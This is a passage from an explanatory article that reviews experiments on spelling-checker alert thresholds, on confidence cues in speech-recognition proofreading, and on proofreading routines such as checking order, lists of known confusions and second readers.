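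Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, also warned all their participants that a simulated spelling checker was not 100% accurate and might highlight correct words or miss mistakes. The experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't show what difference the warning made.

The warning was also a mixed message. According to Gadala's thesis, which reports the same experiment and gives the full wording, the briefing introduced a "unique spell checker" that looked for misused words, "especially homophones". Yet at one of its two settings, the checker left five of the seven wrong homophones in each passage unmarked, so anyone who believed the description had reason to trust the checker where it was weakest. Gadala included the explanation to stop participants from losing trust in the simulated checker, which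 made more mistakes than a normal one, rather than to make them more vigilant.

### Different thresholds for different writers

Gadala and colleagues mainly asked whether some people do better with a checker that marks more words and others with one that marks fewer. It is hard to predict who needs which. They illustrate this with collision alarms in cars. Novice drivers miss more dangers, so a more sensitive alarm could help them, but it would also give more false alarms, which may make them brake suddenly. Likewise, weak spellers need more marks but may be worse at rejecting wrong ones.

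The experiment had 47 participants, about three-quarters of them students and just over half native speakers of English. Each edited four passages of about 650 words, one easy and one difficult at each of the checker's two settings. They had six minutes for an easy passage and nine for a difficult one, which contained more words with unusual spellings. The checker highlighted words in red but suggested no corrections. The researchers presented the two settings as two different checkers and randomised their order.

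The researchers planted the errors and chose the marks so that the checker made the same total number of mistakes at both settings. The table shows the number of marks in each passage, with the less sensitive setting labeled "cautious".

| Passage | Setting | Errors marked | Errors left unmarked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Sensitive | 13 | 0 | 9 |
| Easy | Cautious | 7 | 6 | 3 |
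| Difficult | Sensitive | 17 | 0 | 12 |
| Difficult | Cautious | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The researchers then counted the misspellings that remained and the correct words that participants had made incorrect. Overall, the setting made little difference. In the easy passages, people left an average of 6.8 errors with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the cautious one. In the difficult passages, the averages were 11.6 and 12.0.

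These averages combine different results for stronger and weaker editors. On the easy passages, the stronger half left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting than with the cautious one, while the weaker half did better with the cautious setting. On the difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the stronger ones did about equally well with both. The researchers suggest that some words in the difficult passages were so hard that even good editors could not decide what to do about them, whether or not the checker had marked them.

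The 30% reduction makes sense if unmarked errors do the most harm to good editors. But the sensitive setting marked every error, which no real checker can do. A more realistic change of threshold would still leave some errors for the editor to find alone, so the benefit would probably be smaller. The result also doesn't show that the stronger editors searched more carefully, because they had less need to search when every error was marked.

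The statistical support is mixed. The researchers ran eight tests of their first hypothesis, that the better setting depends on a person's ability, using two kinds of passage, two measures of ability and two ways of counting errors. Only one test was significant (p = 0.040). If there were no real effect and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant about a third of the time, though that figure is only a rough guide because the tests overlapped.

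The second hypothesis, that the effect of ability also changes with the difficulty of the text, received more support. Three of four tests were significant, and the fourth narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). However, Gadala originally predicted that weaker spellers would do better with the cautious setting on both kinds of passage, and the trend on the difficult passages was in the opposite direction. The evidence that the best setting varies is therefore stronger than the evidence for any rule for choosing it.

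The way the researchers identified the stronger editors is also a problem. In the thesis, Gadala first divided people into two groups using a separate 30-word dictation test and found no significant sign that ability changed which setting was better. Gadala then regrouped them by the total number of errors they had left in the four passages and found a significant result on the easy passages. The only significant test in the 2021 report also uses this error total as its measure of ability.

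Sorting people by the same scores used to compare the settings can exaggerate a difference. On the easy passages, scores varied more with the sensitive setting than with the cautious one (standard deviations of 3.1 and 2.6). People who happened to do well with the sensitive setting were therefore more likely to end up in the stronger group, and those who happened to do badly in the weaker one. This could produce some of the reported pattern by chance, although a real effect of ability would also make the scores vary more. The tests of the second hypothesis were still significant with dictation scores, which don't have this problem.

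Nobody in the experiment edited without a checker, so it doesn't replicate the 2005 comparison. It can't show whether either setting was better than no marks, or whether the stronger editors had lost any vigilance.

An unpublished master's thesis by Gray (2012), which Gadala summarises, did include a stage without a checker, followed by stages with a perfect checker and then an imperfect one. Everyone did at least as well with the perfect checker as without one. The imperfect checker helped weaker spellers but made half of the stronger ones worse. This resembles the 2005 result, but about half of the stronger spellers would have done slightly worse by chance even if the imperfect checker had made no difference to them. Everyone also used the checkers in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results.

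### Can writers choose their own threshold?

An adjustable threshold is only useful if somebody can set it well. After the editing task in Gadala and colleagues' experiment, 19 people preferred the sensitive setting, 19 preferred the cautious one and nine had noticed no difference. About two-thirds correctly identified which checker had missed more errors and which had raised more false alarms. But people did not reliably prefer the setting with which they had left fewer errors. Better spellers were no better at choosing, and neither were people for whom the choice made a bigger difference.

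These participants stated a preference afterwards and never adjusted a setting themselves. Studies in which people did adjust settings are not much more encouraging. Gadala and colleagues cite one in which participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, and another in which they usually moved it in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

Gadala and colleagues therefore recommend that suppliers or employers test each tool on its likely users and give guidance based on the results. Such testing would be worthwhile for cancer screening but seems unlikely for office email. A checker might instead adapt to the writer. Wei and Nishimoto also argue for tools that adapt to individual users, though their measure of "awareness" has a flaw similar to that of Gadala's measure of editing ability.

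### Showing how sure the software is

A checker normally underlines a word or leaves it alone. It could instead vary the mark to show how likely the word is to be wrong. In theory, this would help writers reject false alarms, because they could treat a faint mark as a hint and a strong one as a warning. It is less promising for errors the checker misses, because it has usually rated those words as probably correct.

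The best test comes from proofreading text produced by dictation software, a good comparison because the software's mistakes are all valid words. In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2008) had 16 people dictate short paragraphs and then click on every error they found in the resulting text. In half of the paragraphs, the software underlined low-confidence words in red, with a deeper red for lower confidence. The other half had no underlines. The table shows how many errors people found.

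| Errors | No underlining shown | Underlining shown |
|---|---|---|
| Those the software was unsure enough about to underline visibly | 81% | 92% |
| Those it was too sure about to underline visibly | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

The gain on underlined errors was statistically significant. The loss on errors that were not underlined was just as large but not significant (p = 0.085), and it resembles what happened to the strong students in 2005. The overall improvement could easily have been due to chance, and the underlines did not save time. Participants made slightly fewer wrong clicks with the underlines than without, so they were not just clicking on everything underlined in red.

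The overall figures imply that the software underlined about 60% of the errors. If the true gain and loss were both 11 percentage points, underlining would help overall whenever it marked more than half of the errors. Better software would then increase the benefit, although people might trust it more and catch fewer of the errors it missed.

This experiment compared shaded underlines with no underlines, so it doesn't show whether shading works better than an ordinary mark. Vertanen and Kristensson concluded that designers should be careful about displaying confidence unless it is highly accurate. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) found that marks based on a recogniser's confidence still often missed errors or flagged correct words. The marks did not make correction more efficient, and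 participants did not find them helpful.

Cues about a system's confidence have worked better in audio. Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, played recognised text back to people and slowed the audio where the recogniser's confidence was low. This raised the share of errors that listeners detected by a relative 12% (for example, from 50% to 56%). The reason may be that listeners hear every word, whereas readers can skip from one underline to the next. Having drafts read aloud might help writers in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

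### Making the writer do some of the work

A program can make it harder to accept a suggestion without thinking, instead of warning writers that it may be wrong. Tao's students accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to write a reason for each decision. Few people would write a reason for every suggestion, but a checker could require a little more effort than a click.

In *Tools That Teach Too*, Fleming (2019) built several spelling checkers. The first made people edit the misspelled part of a word, and the second made them type out the whole correct word. A third corrected words automatically but highlighted the changes. Only the first left people better at spelling on a later test than ordinary checkers did, so requiring more typing was apparently not enough.

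Fleming measured what people had learned, not how many errors they left in a text, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these designs keeps writers vigilant. Highlighting automatic changes still seems a sensible remedy for wrong words that autocorrect inserts, because it points out changes the writer may have missed. Highlighting would need its own test, in which some of the automatic replacements are wrong and others are right.

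### Should proofreading come before or after the checker?

Most published advice is to run the checker before proofreading. Macmillan tells students to proofread carefully even after using the checker, and to take more care with more important documents. *Research Writing* (1996) recommends a word-by-word reading as the last step in editing. *Spelling Errors*, a training page for professional proofreaders, advises running the checker before reading the document, partly to get used to any unfamiliar terms. None of these sources reports a test of this order.

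If writers run the checker first, their final reading can catch wrong words they accepted from it. But the checker removes most of the easy errors, so they are looking for the few that remain in a text that seems finished. Proofreading first, with the marks hidden, leaves more errors to find and keeps writers from taking a missing underline as a sign that a word is correct. Hiding the marks also removes a distraction during drafting.

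Reading a text once with the checker off, then turning it on, could help the skilled writer in the earlier invented example. That writer left 4.0 errors in the first text without the checker and 4.5 with it. If the first reading caught 60% of the hard errors and the writer then used the checker as before, 3.3 errors would remain. The routine would leave fewer errors than having no checker as long as the first reading caught more than about 43% of the hard errors.

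A first reading with the checker off might not catch 60% of errors, because the writer knows the checker will be used afterward. In Gadala's study, eye specialists were less ready to recommend treatment when they expected to see a computer's estimate later. Writers might likewise pass over a doubtful word because the checker will look at it next, and then find that the checker hasn't marked it. To avoid this, they would have to settle every doubt before turning the checker on.

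Some evidence suggests that marks are useful after an unaided reading. Gadala describes a 2004 experiment by Figueredo and Varnhagen in which people read an essay without marks and then a copy with every error marked. About a third of the errors that average spellers corrected in the marked copy were ones they had missed in the unmarked one. Some of these corrections may have been lucky guesses, since a mark often makes the right correction obvious. The marks were also perfect, and nobody read the marked copy first, so the experiment doesn't show which order leaves fewer errors. McCarthy's high-school students, who saw marks only when they pressed a button, improved their essays' mechanics, but no comparison group had marks all the time.

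### Searching for known confusions

Writers can also search for the kinds of error that a checker tends to miss. Macmillan advises people who know they mix up words such as "there" and "their" to look for them after running the checker. In Poynter (2007), a newspaper editor proposed a short list of words for reporters and copy editors to read with extra caution. The editor had just caught "faulty person" in place of "faculty person", and had more than once seen "pubic meeting" in place of "public meeting".

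The list could include wrong words that checkers suggest. Igo's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* gives the example of "definantly", for which the only suggestion was "defiantly", leading to sentences such as "Lincoln is defiantly the best president America ever had". Other examples are "allot" for "alot" and "infinity" for "infinitly". Newer checkers may handle these better, so writers would do well to base the list on their own past mistakes.

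This routine suits the problem better than a general instruction to be careful because it replaces a long search for any rare error with a short search for particular words. The writer examines each one whether or not the checker has marked it. In the nearest test, the experiment with students who had reading difficulties, a special homophone tool helped them more than highlighting the homophones did. That suggests a list should also explain how to tell the words apart. The list can't help with confusions the writer doesn't know about, or with missing words, which can't be searched for.

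### A second reader

A colleague may know a spelling that the writer doesn't, and has no memory of the intended sentence, so is less likely to read it in place of the actual one. EditFast's *The errors that survive are correctly spelled* makes this second argument for hiring a proofreader, who will "read the words that are there". Burgoyne's experiments showed that the evidence that writers are worse at proofreading their own text is uncertain, but a second reader could help even if writers are no worse at it. If two people each miss 40% of the hard errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 16%. In practice the figure would be higher, because people tend to overlook the same short, common words.

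Gadala used existing breast screening data to examine how much the choice of second reader matters. Gadala paired readers' decisions and counted a patient as called back if either reader had picked that patient out. Pairs with complementary abilities caught more cancers than random pairs, but some also raised many more false alarms. Pairs that combined a reader who caught many cancers with one who called back many patients caught 92% of cancers but correctly cleared only 54% of healthy patients. Years of experience had almost no relation to ability, and pairs with different amounts of experience caught 85% of cancers and cleared 72% of healthy patients.

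The best second reader for a document may therefore be someone who notices different things from the first reader, even if someone more senior is available. False alarms matter less than in screening, because the writer can discuss a doubtful change before making it. However, the pairs in Gadala's analysis were hypothetical, and real colleagues might each search less carefully because they expect the other to find the errors.

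A second reader who sees the first reader's copy, with the same underlines and the same unmarked errors, may make the same mistakes. A copy without marks seems safer, though no experiment appears to have compared the two. Another of Gadala's simulations suggested that discussing only the cases the first reader was unsure about could be more effective than having two people read everything. Asking a colleague about a few doubtful sentences is quicker than asking for a full reading, but it can't reveal an error the writer never noticed.
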